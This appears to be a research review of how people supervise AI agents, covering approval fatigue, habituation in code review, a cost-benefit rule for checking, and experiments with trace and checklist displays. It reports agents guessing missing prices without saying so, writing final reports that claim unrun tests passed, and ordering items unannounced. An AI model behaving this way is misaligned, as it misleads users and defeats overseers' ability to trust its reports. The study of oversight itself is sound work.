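The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers' explanation may have made the details seem more harmful than participants would otherwise have thought. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues point out that writing a reply first probably made people more alert than handing over the whole task would have. All the agent's replies contained leaks, so the study can't show how often people would reject a harmless one.

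The study also has limited relevance to live supervision, although Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence about users who "directly observed an agent's actions". Participants saw only the final text and could read it for as long as they liked. A user watching live might see the same message for only a few seconds before the agent clicked "send".

### Visible and hidden work

Tang et al. and Zhang et al. both compared overseeing an agent with doing the task oneself. Those conditions differ in who does the work as well as in what the person sees, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of watching. A better test would give two groups the same agent, show its clicks to only one group, and count the errors each group accepted. No published study appears to have done this with a screen-operating agent.

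In the closest experiment, *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), 45 people in a car simulator gave a voice assistant requests that took several steps. In the paper's example, the user wants to visit someone whose address is in an email, and to stop at a fast charger if the battery gets low. In one condition, the assistant acknowledged the request and then stayed silent until it had finished. In the other, it gave its planned steps and interim results as it worked, by voice and on a display. Every participant tried both, sometimes while driving.

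People trusted the assistant more when they could follow its steps. The effect size (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) was 0.38, which usually counts as small to medium. The assistant also seemed much faster to them (1.01), and they reported slightly less workload (−0.26). The lower workload suggests that following an agent need not be tiring if the updates are short and well timed, unlike the crowded panels that Operator's supervisors complained about.

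The researchers didn't measure whether people caught mistakes. One update tells the driver that the assistant has found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts, so a driver looking for a different Bergheim could object, but we don't know how many would.

Chen and colleagues have argued that a watch mode may backfire, because users who can see an agent at work may assume it is safe and supervise it less well. The car experiment supports part of this argument, because trust rose when only the feedback changed. It is still unclear whether the extra trust makes people less careful.

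### When watchers step in

The main argument for a live view is that it gives users a chance to step in, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) makes the same point when comparing agents that operate a screen with agents that work through direct connections between programs. Neither paper measured what users do.

Some users interviewed for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) said they followed an agent's operations closely, took over by hand in risky situations, and insisted on confirmation for sensitive tasks. Participants in *DroidRetriever* (2025), a study of a phone agent that ticks off its steps on a checklist, said the checklist and a takeover function strengthened their sense of control. Several valued being able to interrupt even when nothing had gone wrong, because it eased their worries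 about relying on the agent too much. These self-reports can't show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

In the eye-tracking experiment, when the shopping assistant acted for users and gave only brief messages, the odds that they would reverse one of its choices were about three times as high as when it only made recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.9). This suggests that users did not passively accept what the assistant did. But part of the difference may come from how the study counted reversals. Users can often ignore a recommendation they dislike, but if the item is already in the basket they have to take it out, which counts as a reversal.

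In the same experiment, the longer messages raised trust in the acting assistant by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale but made no reliable difference to how often people reversed its choices. People can apparently trust an agent more and still correct it, at least over three short shopping tasks. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that people verified an agent's work better when they could question and redirect it at each step, though they were then doing more than watching.

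The studies suggest that people watching an agent are most likely to catch errors that appear on the pages it opens and conflict with something they already have in mind. When Tang and colleagues' participants shopped alone, 70% noticed and removed the extra item in the basket, because they had come to buy one pack of paper towels and could see two products. They did much worse with the clause in the terms, which they had to read to find, and with the demand to register, which several accepted as normal. A museum visitor who wants to go on Saturday will therefore probably notice if the agent clicks Sunday, but is much less likely to notice that the museum's own shop was two results further down, because the agent never opened it.

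People notice even obvious errors only if they are looking. Tang and colleagues' participants had nothing else to do while the recording played, and each recording showed a single agent. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of what people do while an agent works, describes more divided attention. Because the agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment, users who turn to something else still have to keep checking on it. Four participants said they ran several agents at once, which is increasingly common among people who use AI to write code, and one described "skipping between conversations" to keep track of them. Someone who works like this might look at the museum's calendar only after the agent has moved on to the payment form.

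## Do users check less as they get used to an agent?

In most of the experiments described so far, people supervised an unfamiliar agent for about an hour. Research on automation complacency suggests that they would check less after the agent had worked correctly for weeks. Nobody appears to have followed users of a screen-operating agent for that long, so the best evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run programs. This evidence may not fully apply to screen-operating agents, because programmers can usually test an agent's code before relying on it, whereas a museum visitor can't test a ticket.

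### An hour with a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users, eight of them students. Participants said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," said one. Several had noticed their own lapses only when something went visibly wrong. One said that receiving a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

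The researchers drew on the interviews to design an experiment with 36 programmers. It also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful, and for how long. Each participant used the coding agent for six short tasks, such as working out what gym members owed after refunds. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a silent error that passed the automatic checks, and in two it made an error that failed them, with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. After three tasks, one of each kind, participants saw how their solutions had done, then did three more in the same order.

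Participants found and fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but in 23 of these they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In the refund task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so participants had to read the code or test a charge together with a refund to find the error. Participants' tests exposed the error in 35 tasks. They overlooked the evidence in five of these, and in another four they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

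Success rose from 10 of 36 tasks in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Participants did extra checks about as often in both rounds, but recognised the error in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31%. So people can get better at supervising an agent as they use it. However, the participants had just seen which of their solutions had failed, feedback that ordinary users rarely get. One said this feedback made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

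Prior experience with agents didn't predict who found the silent errors. This is weak evidence against the idea that heavy users check badly, because the sample was small and the researchers didn't follow anyone over time. Results did differ by programming skill, with the six beginners fixing 17% of the silent errors and the seven advanced programmers fixing 57%.

The most suggestive result came from the order of the tasks. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, and that a single success may undo the effect.

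The 11 tasks came from only six people, though, and the two groups had partly different tasks, some with errors that were much harder to find. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for each task's average success rate (p = 0.02), but the adjustment relies on very few cases. When the silent error came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed it 39% of the time. If one success had merely returned people to that rate, they should have fixed about four of the 11 errors. They fixed fewer, so either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were to begin with, which would be surprising, or the six people did unusually badly by chance. The 39% baseline is also imperfect, because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

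### Approvals in everyday use

Data from real use cover longer periods. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. The agent works in turns that typically last about 45 seconds. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

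Some of the increase in automatic approval may have little to do with growing trust. New users start with the default setting and may take a while to find automatic approval. The most experienced users also used the agent unusually often, so they may have been readier to trust it from the start. The figures cover people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so someone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

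Users who still see permission requests accept nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93%, and the company's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are for routine commands that users should accept, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work.

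To see whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

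This is the most direct evidence that people check less as they approve more requests, at least within a session. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly all along. The testers also had little to lose in an artificial environment. Anthropic used the result to support making auto mode the new default in its own product. In auto mode, a classifier takes the user's place, as in Claude in Chrome, and it blocked 89% of the same commands.

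In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar decline over several months. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

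From January to June 2025, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Smaller changes can't explain the rise in approvals of the agents' code either, because the agents' changes didn't get any shorter.

Yu and colleagues think that habit explains the pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have approved more changes but still examined them as closely. But comments are a weak measure of how closely reviewers read, since a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may not leave any. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if people read just as carefully. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. The median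 time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it can't show how long anyone spent reading.

### Less oversight or a different kind?

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee agents, but have switched from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, since users have to be paying some attention to interrupt.

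Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

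Part of the increase in interruptions may also come from the switch to automatic approval. Someone who approves each step can object by refusing a request. Once requests are off, interrupting is the only way to object during a turn, so the same number of objections would produce more interruptions. Anthropic also reports the two trends as separate averages, which don't show whether the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. The averages may combine people who watch closely with people who never look.

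Users can also intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they probably had less to correct.

Whether watching can replace approval depends on whether the user can still fix an error they didn't see in time. A programmer can often undo an edit or find the problem in a later test, but a user of a screen-operating agent may be unable to undo a click on "Place order". One Reddit user quoted in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* said their agent ordered two items without telling them. For someone who is busy elsewhere while the agent shops, automatic approval probably means less oversight. Anthropic warns that its findings may not apply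 to work that is harder to verify than code.

The gradual move from approving each step to watching the agent may soon become rare. Auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. New users will therefore start with automatic approval and skip the period of step-by-step checking, when earlier users could learn what the agent tends to get wrong.

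### When skipping a check makes sense

Checking less can be reasonable, because checks take time and most of them find nothing. A simple rule is to check a run when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the run contains an error, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal it, $L$ is the loss that the check would then prevent, and $c$ is the cost of checking, including time wasted on false alarms. Suppose that $d$ is 0.4, about the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed silent errors. An error that slips through takes 100 minutes to put right, and a check takes two minutes. If one run in ten is wrong ($p = 0.10$), each check saves four minutes on average and is worth doing. If one run in a hundred is wrong ($p = 0.01$), it saves only 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, and isn't. Checking breaks even when one run in twenty is wrong.

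By this rule, a user who checks every run in the first week and hardly any in the third may be responding sensibly to a reliable agent. Checking can also take enough time and effort to cancel the benefit of using an agent. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* reports that some users found their agent so slow, and its requests for confirmation so constant, that they felt they might as well do the task themselves.

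One weakness of the rule is that $L$ is an average, which can hide rare but very large losses. If 99 errors out of 100 waste ten minutes each and the last wastes 150 hours, the average is still about 100 minutes. If one run in a hundred goes wrong, a user following the rule wouldn't check, but someone who couldn't tolerate losing 150 hours might sensibly check anyway. $L$ should also include harm to other people. A user who counts only their own time won't check often enough whether the agent's messages give away an employer's secrets.

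Users can reduce this problem by applying the rule to individual actions. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A user who spent two minutes checking each irreversible action would need 16 minutes per thousand actions, compared with more than 33 hours to check them all. Checking only the irreversible actions would protect against an accidental deletion or a mistaken payment. It would help less with the museum reseller, because the agent picks the seller well before the payment.

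Another weakness is that users have to estimate $p$, and they can count only the errors they find. Suppose one run in ten is wrong and a user checks every run. If $d$ is 0.4, the user will find an error in only one run in 25. Taking this for the true error rate, they will calculate that a check saves 1.6 minutes, when it really saves four, and stop checking. They will then find even fewer errors, which will seem to confirm that they were right to stop.

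A short streak of successes can also mislead users. Even if a user could spot every error, 30 correct runs in a row would be compatible with an error rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The user would need 59 correct runs in a row to be confident that the rate was below the break-even point of 5%, and by then the agent or the website might have changed.

The rule also leaves out the effect of practice, because it treats $d$ as fixed. The coding experiment suggests that $d$ depends on skill. At the beginners' success rate of 17%, a two-minute check is worth doing only if at least 12% of runs are wrong, while at the advanced programmers' rate of 57%, the threshold is 3.5%. Experts therefore have more reason to check than beginners do. If experts lost skill because they had stopped doing the work, their checks would become less useful, and the rule would then justify even less checking.

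One could add the value of practice, $B$, and check whenever $pdL + B > c$. If one run in a hundred is wrong, the practice would have to be worth at least 1.6 minutes per check for checking to be justified. Whether it is worth that much is hard to say, partly because reading an agent's work may be poor practice for doing the work oneself.

### Do agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that loss of skill is already a serious problem. It argues that good oversight requires knowledge of the task, critical thinking and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and that people who leave the work to agents get less practice at all of these, so they become worse at supervising.

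They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary is fluent and easy to skim. If training treats that approval as a success, the next version of the agent will produce more summaries that are easy to approve, and users will examine its work even less.

The evidence cited to show that users check less as they get used to an agent is mostly indirect. It includes classic research on automation, such as Bainbridge's essay and Endsley and Kiris's experiment. It also includes interviews with experienced developers, some of whom trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. The interviews show that experts take risky shortcuts, but not that they used to check more carefully. Another study recorded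 brain activity with scalp electrodes and found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but these people weren't supervising an agent.

None of this evidence comes from tracking people who supervise agents and measuring whether they get worse at it. The idea that they do is plausible, but it is inferred from older automation and other uses of AI. Much of that evidence concerns people who let a machine do a task for them, so it can't show that overseeing is itself harmful. The training loop is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and support it partly with research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them.

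Some users say they are becoming dependent. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now generated all their code. Another saw the loss of skill as a trade-off, since people who avoided AI would fall behind those who used it. A participant in the experiment accepted code without understanding all of it, and another did so because writing it independently would have taken too long. These comments suggest that some people notice the drawbacks of relying on AI and accept them. Measuring how much skill they have lost would require testing them without AI.

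Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so the effects may be modest and temporary. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Following a plan with many steps as the agent carries it out is much more demanding than judging a web page. They add that more and more users report difficulty staying attentive, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

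The comparison with search engines is the strongest part of the reply, but it shows only that adapting to agents is harder, not that it is impossible. The reports from users are weak evidence because they consist of a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post and a doctor's essay about software that writes up consultations. There is also some evidence that people adapt. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants nearly doubled their success rate after seeing their mistakes, and experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often. Most users probably lack the feedback they need to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its supervisor catches them, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

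Rapid progress could make agents more reliable or less. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones. If agents nevertheless make fewer mistakes overall, each check will be less likely to find one, and users will have less reason to keep checking. They will then have had little recent practice at finding the mistakes that remain.

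## Does a record of the agent's steps help users find its mistakes?

Agents usually keep a trace, which is a record of their plan, actions, reasons and screenshots. In principle, users can do something else while the agent works, such as answering email, and check the trace afterwards. Many would rather not watch the agent, and one participant in a Microsoft study said that following it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

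*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* provides the fullest evidence on traces. Its three studies all used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's browser agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with AI agents.

### What Magentic-UI shows

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that shows the agent's plan and actions. Before the agent starts, it proposes a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit. While it works, the left half of the window lists each step of the plan, with the agent's actions and reasons underneath. When a step is finished, the display folds that step's actions under a summary so the text doesn't overwhelm the user. The right half has a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The run ends with a written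 final answer.

On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had only two steps. A plan for the museum visit might therefore read "find tickets" and "add two tickets to the basket". To discover that the agent had passed over the museum's own shop, the visitor would have to expand the right step and study the screenshot of the search results.

A newer agent, MagenticLite, still has this kind of record, a sequential log of actions in its central panel, according to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*.

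### The price of an aquarium pass

In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, list a website's tuna appetiser recipes in a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

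The family consisted of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, who would visit four times in a year. Their saving is

$$S = 4\,(2a + y + t) - P$$

where $a$ is the price of an adult's day ticket, $y$ and $t$ are the prices for the older and younger child, and $P$ is the total price of the annual passes. When the agent couldn't find the youth price, it often guessed one and carried on. Since the family would visit four times, a guess that is $5 too low for one child makes the answer $20 too low. The result still looks like a sensible saving, so the guess becomes a silent error.

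The agent guessed the youth price in six attempts at the task. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the ticket price. Only two participants noticed this. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers didn't count this assumption as an error, because they accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

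Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, plans or screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to relate to what the agent was doing. Four concentrated on the final result instead of the record of the agent's steps, and another four investigated only when the result looked wrong. Investigating only then saves time and catches an obvious error such as a missing pizza, but users have no reason to investigate a saving that looks plausible, even if it is wrong.

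Some participants noticed a problem but accepted the result anyway. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another received five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. Accepting five recipes may have been sensible, because the participant knew what was missing and didn't need it. Trusting the aquarium prices is closer to over-reliance, because the participant had a reason to doubt them and didn't know how inaccurate they were.

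### Three shorter records

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays of finished runs. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes connected by arrows. The citation display was a short text that gave the answer, justified it and outlined what the agent had done. The specification was a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. If someone wanted the price of a train on Friday, for example, one requirement would be that the search covered Friday's trains. For a museum membership, the agent might have assumed that the family wouldn't bring guests. In all three displays, participants could click on an item to see the relevant screenshots with the important parts highlighted, and they could always open the full trace.

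The flowchart is a process-centred record because it shows how the agent reached its answer. The specification is outcome-centred because it states what must be true for the answer to be right. The citation display is partly process-centred and partly outcome-centred.

The researchers made the displays by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was wrong. If the agent had wrongly written that it met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. Participants then said whether the result was correct, choosing "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm". Each display had two wrong results and one right one.

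| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification, but the researchers didn't balance the tasks across the displays. Everyone who used the flowchart judged one set of runs, including a search for family-friendly hikes in Yellowstone, and everyone who used the specification judged another, including a search for gyms near a museum in West Virginia. The errors in the specification's set may have been easier to find. The gap between 9 and 15 wrong results could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14), and the test doesn't account for each participant having judged two of them.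 Participants also spent about two minutes longer with the specification, and the extra time might have helped regardless of the display.

Participants took about as long to check the agent's work as they expected the task to take by hand. They gave these estimates before each review, and the average estimates for the three displays ranged from 7.1 to 7.7 minutes. The review times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, so an ordinary check would be quicker.

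### Readier to accept, or worse at judging?

The signal detection formulas introduced earlier allow a rough calculation that the researchers did not make. If a hit is judging a wrong result to be wrong, and a false alarm is judging a right result to be wrong, then sensitivity $d'$ is about 1.1 for the flowchart and 1.0 for the citation display, and the criterion $c$ is about 0.83 and 0.46 respectively. On these figures, people could tell right results from wrong ones about equally well with either display, but the flowchart made them more inclined to accept results.

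The specification produced no false alarms, so calculating its $d'$ requires the correction that Peh and colleagues use for extreme scores. With that correction, the specification's $d'$ is about 2.1, compared with 0.9 for each of the others, and its $c$ is 0.70, close to the flowchart's corrected value of 0.73. If the tasks had been comparable, this would mean that the specification improved people's judgement without making them more suspicious.

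The samples are far too small to rely on these values. If one more participant had rejected the flowchart's correct result, its $d'$ would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.7.

The scoring also makes the flowchart's users look readier to accept results than they may have been. The researchers counted "insufficient information" as correct on tasks where they judged it a reasonable answer. With the citation display, those were the two tasks with wrong results, so doubt was always scored as rejection. With the flowchart, they were the task with the right result and only one of the two with wrong results. A participant who answered "insufficient information" every time would therefore have scored two hits and one false alarm with the citation display, but one hit and no false alarms with the flowchart. Every participant gave that answer on at least one task, so the scoring could account for some of the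 difference in $c$.

### Why a reasonable process reassures people

Participants' comments support the idea that records focused on the agent's process encourage users to accept its results. Six of the 12 said they accepted a wrong result because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Four were reassured by the presence of evidence, such as screenshots that seemed to cover everything they would have looked for.

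A reasonable process is some evidence that a result is right, because it makes it less likely that the agent left out a necessary step. The agent may still have carried out a step badly. In the Yellowstone task, the agent had to find hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for reading the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children. If the flowchart had included a box labelled "read reviews", the process would have looked complete even if the agent had misread every review.

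The more often an agent's steps look reasonable when its result is wrong, the less reasonable steps should reassure users. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all runs are right, and that the steps look reasonable in 95% of right runs and 80% of wrong ones. Seeing reasonable steps then raises the chance that a run is right only from 50% to 54%. The real difference between right and wrong runs may well be small, because language models are good at writing sensible plans.

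Removing the process also caused problems. Some participants felt lost without the order of events, and one complained that the specification's context was "very torn apart". Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. On average, they ranked the original Magentic-UI display last for overall preference, but the eight who answered a further question ranked it first for checking results because it had the most detail.

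### Faster and surer, but hardly more accurate

The third study combined the checklist with the trace. Above the detailed record, participants saw the requirements and assumptions, each with a short explanation. A green tick marked a requirement that the agent had apparently met, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on an item scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both. The researchers again prepared this material by hand, following the agent's own reasoning, including its mistakes.

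Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. The researchers balanced the tasks and the order this time. The agent ran on GPT-5, a leading model at the time, and its wrong results were believable. In one, it named one member of Apple's board of directors when three fitted the description. In another, it calculated that a group would save $195 on passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, when the correct figure was $265.

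Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface, a negligible to small effect (Hedges' $g$ = 0.18). The table gives a more detailed comparison, with counts calculated from the reported averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
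| Confidence after accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong results with both interfaces. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because participants rejected two correct results when they used the ordinary trace. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface ($g = -0.65$), but the 95% confidence interval, from −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero.

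More worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident with the new interface ($g = 0.85$). With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure after accepting a wrong result than after accepting a right one, and that doubt could lead someone to check again before paying. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. This result is also imprecise (confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88) because it comes from comparing 11 missed errors with 11 others.

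The ticks may be partly responsible, as the researchers suggest, because green marks are easy to see and some were wrong. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to check. Nine of them looked at calculations, but people who confirmed the sums could still miss an error elsewhere. A correct sum doesn't show that the agent was right about the aquarium pass if it guessed one of the prices.

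In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. Their tool, HANSEL, picks out the web pages an agent used for its answer and reopens them with the same searches and filters. It highlights the relevant parts, and users can click around the pages and correct mistakes. For instance, when an agent had looked for cheap student flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user could see the location and change it without repeating the rest of the search.

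Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. For four answers they used HANSEL, and for the other four they had the agent's response and links to its sources. They had access to a full list of the agent's steps in both conditions. Participants had to submit the right answer, which is harder than recognising a wrong one. Those who succeeded took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer 68% of the time with HANSEL and 61% of the time without it, a difference of two answers out of 28. Overall accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 without it.

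Some of HANSEL's users used the highlighted pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others, like the flowchart's users, mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps and accepted the answer without checking whether it had taken them correctly.

Both studies were small and could have missed a worthwhile gain in accuracy. In the Microsoft study, the confidence interval for accuracy ran from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both a moderate decline and a large improvement. Saving time is also a benefit, because people are more likely to make a check that takes two minutes than one that takes three. But neither study gives good reason to think that a tidier record makes users much better at catching errors, and both suggest that it makes them more confident in their ability to do so.

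### Detail buries errors and summaries hide them

HANSEL's designers examined 96 runs by web agents and marked each step that someone would need in order to trace or verify the answer. The runs averaged 12 steps, of which only three were needed. The others were mostly page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and searches that led nowhere. A user who reads the complete record therefore spends most of the time on steps that don't help them check the result, and may be skimming when they reach one that does, such as a step where the agent guessed a price.

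A summary avoids this by leaving things out, but someone or something has to decide what to leave out. A summary of the aquarium run that reads "found the ticket prices and calculated the saving" omits the guess. A more detailed summary could include the guess, but only if the system writing it recognised that the guess was important.

Often that system is the agent itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared the final messages that coding agents wrote for their users with logs of what the agents had done in more than 5,000 real sessions. On average, the messages referred to only about one action in eleven, which is expected because the typical session had 59 actions and the typical message made four claims. A more troubling finding is that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its message resembled the plan instead of the work.

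That comparison used the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing files, so it doesn't show that the messages were wrong about the results. A few clearly were, including one in which the agent reported that all tests had passed although its log contained no test run. A screen-operating agent's final message could have the same weakness, but nobody has yet made this comparison for such an agent.

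In the Microsoft study, the only failure on the pizza task came from text that didn't match the screen. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two. A screenshot of the basket would have shown this, because the browser produces the image and the agent can't paraphrase it. This is a good reason to link every important claim to a screenshot, as all the newer displays do.

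Even an accurate record covers only what the agent came across. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent that searched an archive for records from a particular year. The database had 4,772 matching documents, but the search tool returned 20 and reported that it had found 20. The agent reviewed those and moved on. A user who compared the agent's answer with the log would find no discrepancy.

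Something similar happened with the tuna recipes. In most of the wrong attempts, the agent had not scrolled through the website's appetiser section, although its heading was visible. The screenshots would have accurately shown the part of the page that the agent saw. In the third study, all 12 participants worried during at least one task that the agent hadn't been thorough enough. One said of its search, "I can't really check that."

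### Listing what the agent assumed

The list of assumptions is the most promising part of the specification, because it shows users choices they never made. A family can read "Assumed that the family does not live in Washington" and immediately know whether it is true. A tick beside "found the correct ticket price" only marks success, so the user can do little except agree. Listing assumptions also avoids interrupting the user over every small choice during the run.

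Six participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Participants in the third study thought the list would be more useful in everyday life, which makes sense because the experiment gave them other people's tasks, each with one right answer. Even so, three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them. These studies may therefore underestimate how much such a list would help people with their own tasks.

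No experiment has isolated the effect of listing assumptions. The third study added ticks, highlights, links and assumptions together, so the assumptions could have helped people while the ticks made them overconfident. Researchers could separate these effects by showing the same runs to three groups, one with only the trace, one with added ticks and one with added assumptions.

*MUSE* (2026) studied a tool that helps people understand and steer data-analysis agents. Participants succeeded 90% of the time in two conditions and 50% of the time in a third, which gave no explicit warnings about possible mistakes. The agents' most common mistake, at 56%, was making unverified assumptions about how the data was organised. But users paid less attention to warnings about what the data meant than to warnings that came with a clear fix. If the same is true of screen-operating agents, a warning such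 as "assumed non-resident prices" might work better with a button that recalculates the saving for residents.

An assumption can also be easier to judge when users see it alongside the alternatives. A participant in the second study pointed out that citations lead people only to the sources the agent used. Attention narrowed in a similar way among people who watched an agent shop and never looked at the other products.

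*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to give scientists a broader view of what their research agents do during hours of unattended work. It draws a run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and includes the agent's reasons for each choice. In an experiment, 14 researchers reported that they understood the agent's decisions better and reviewed the run with less effort using Atlas than using an ordinary chat window and list of outputs. These self-reports don't establish whether Atlas helped them find more of the agent's mistakes.

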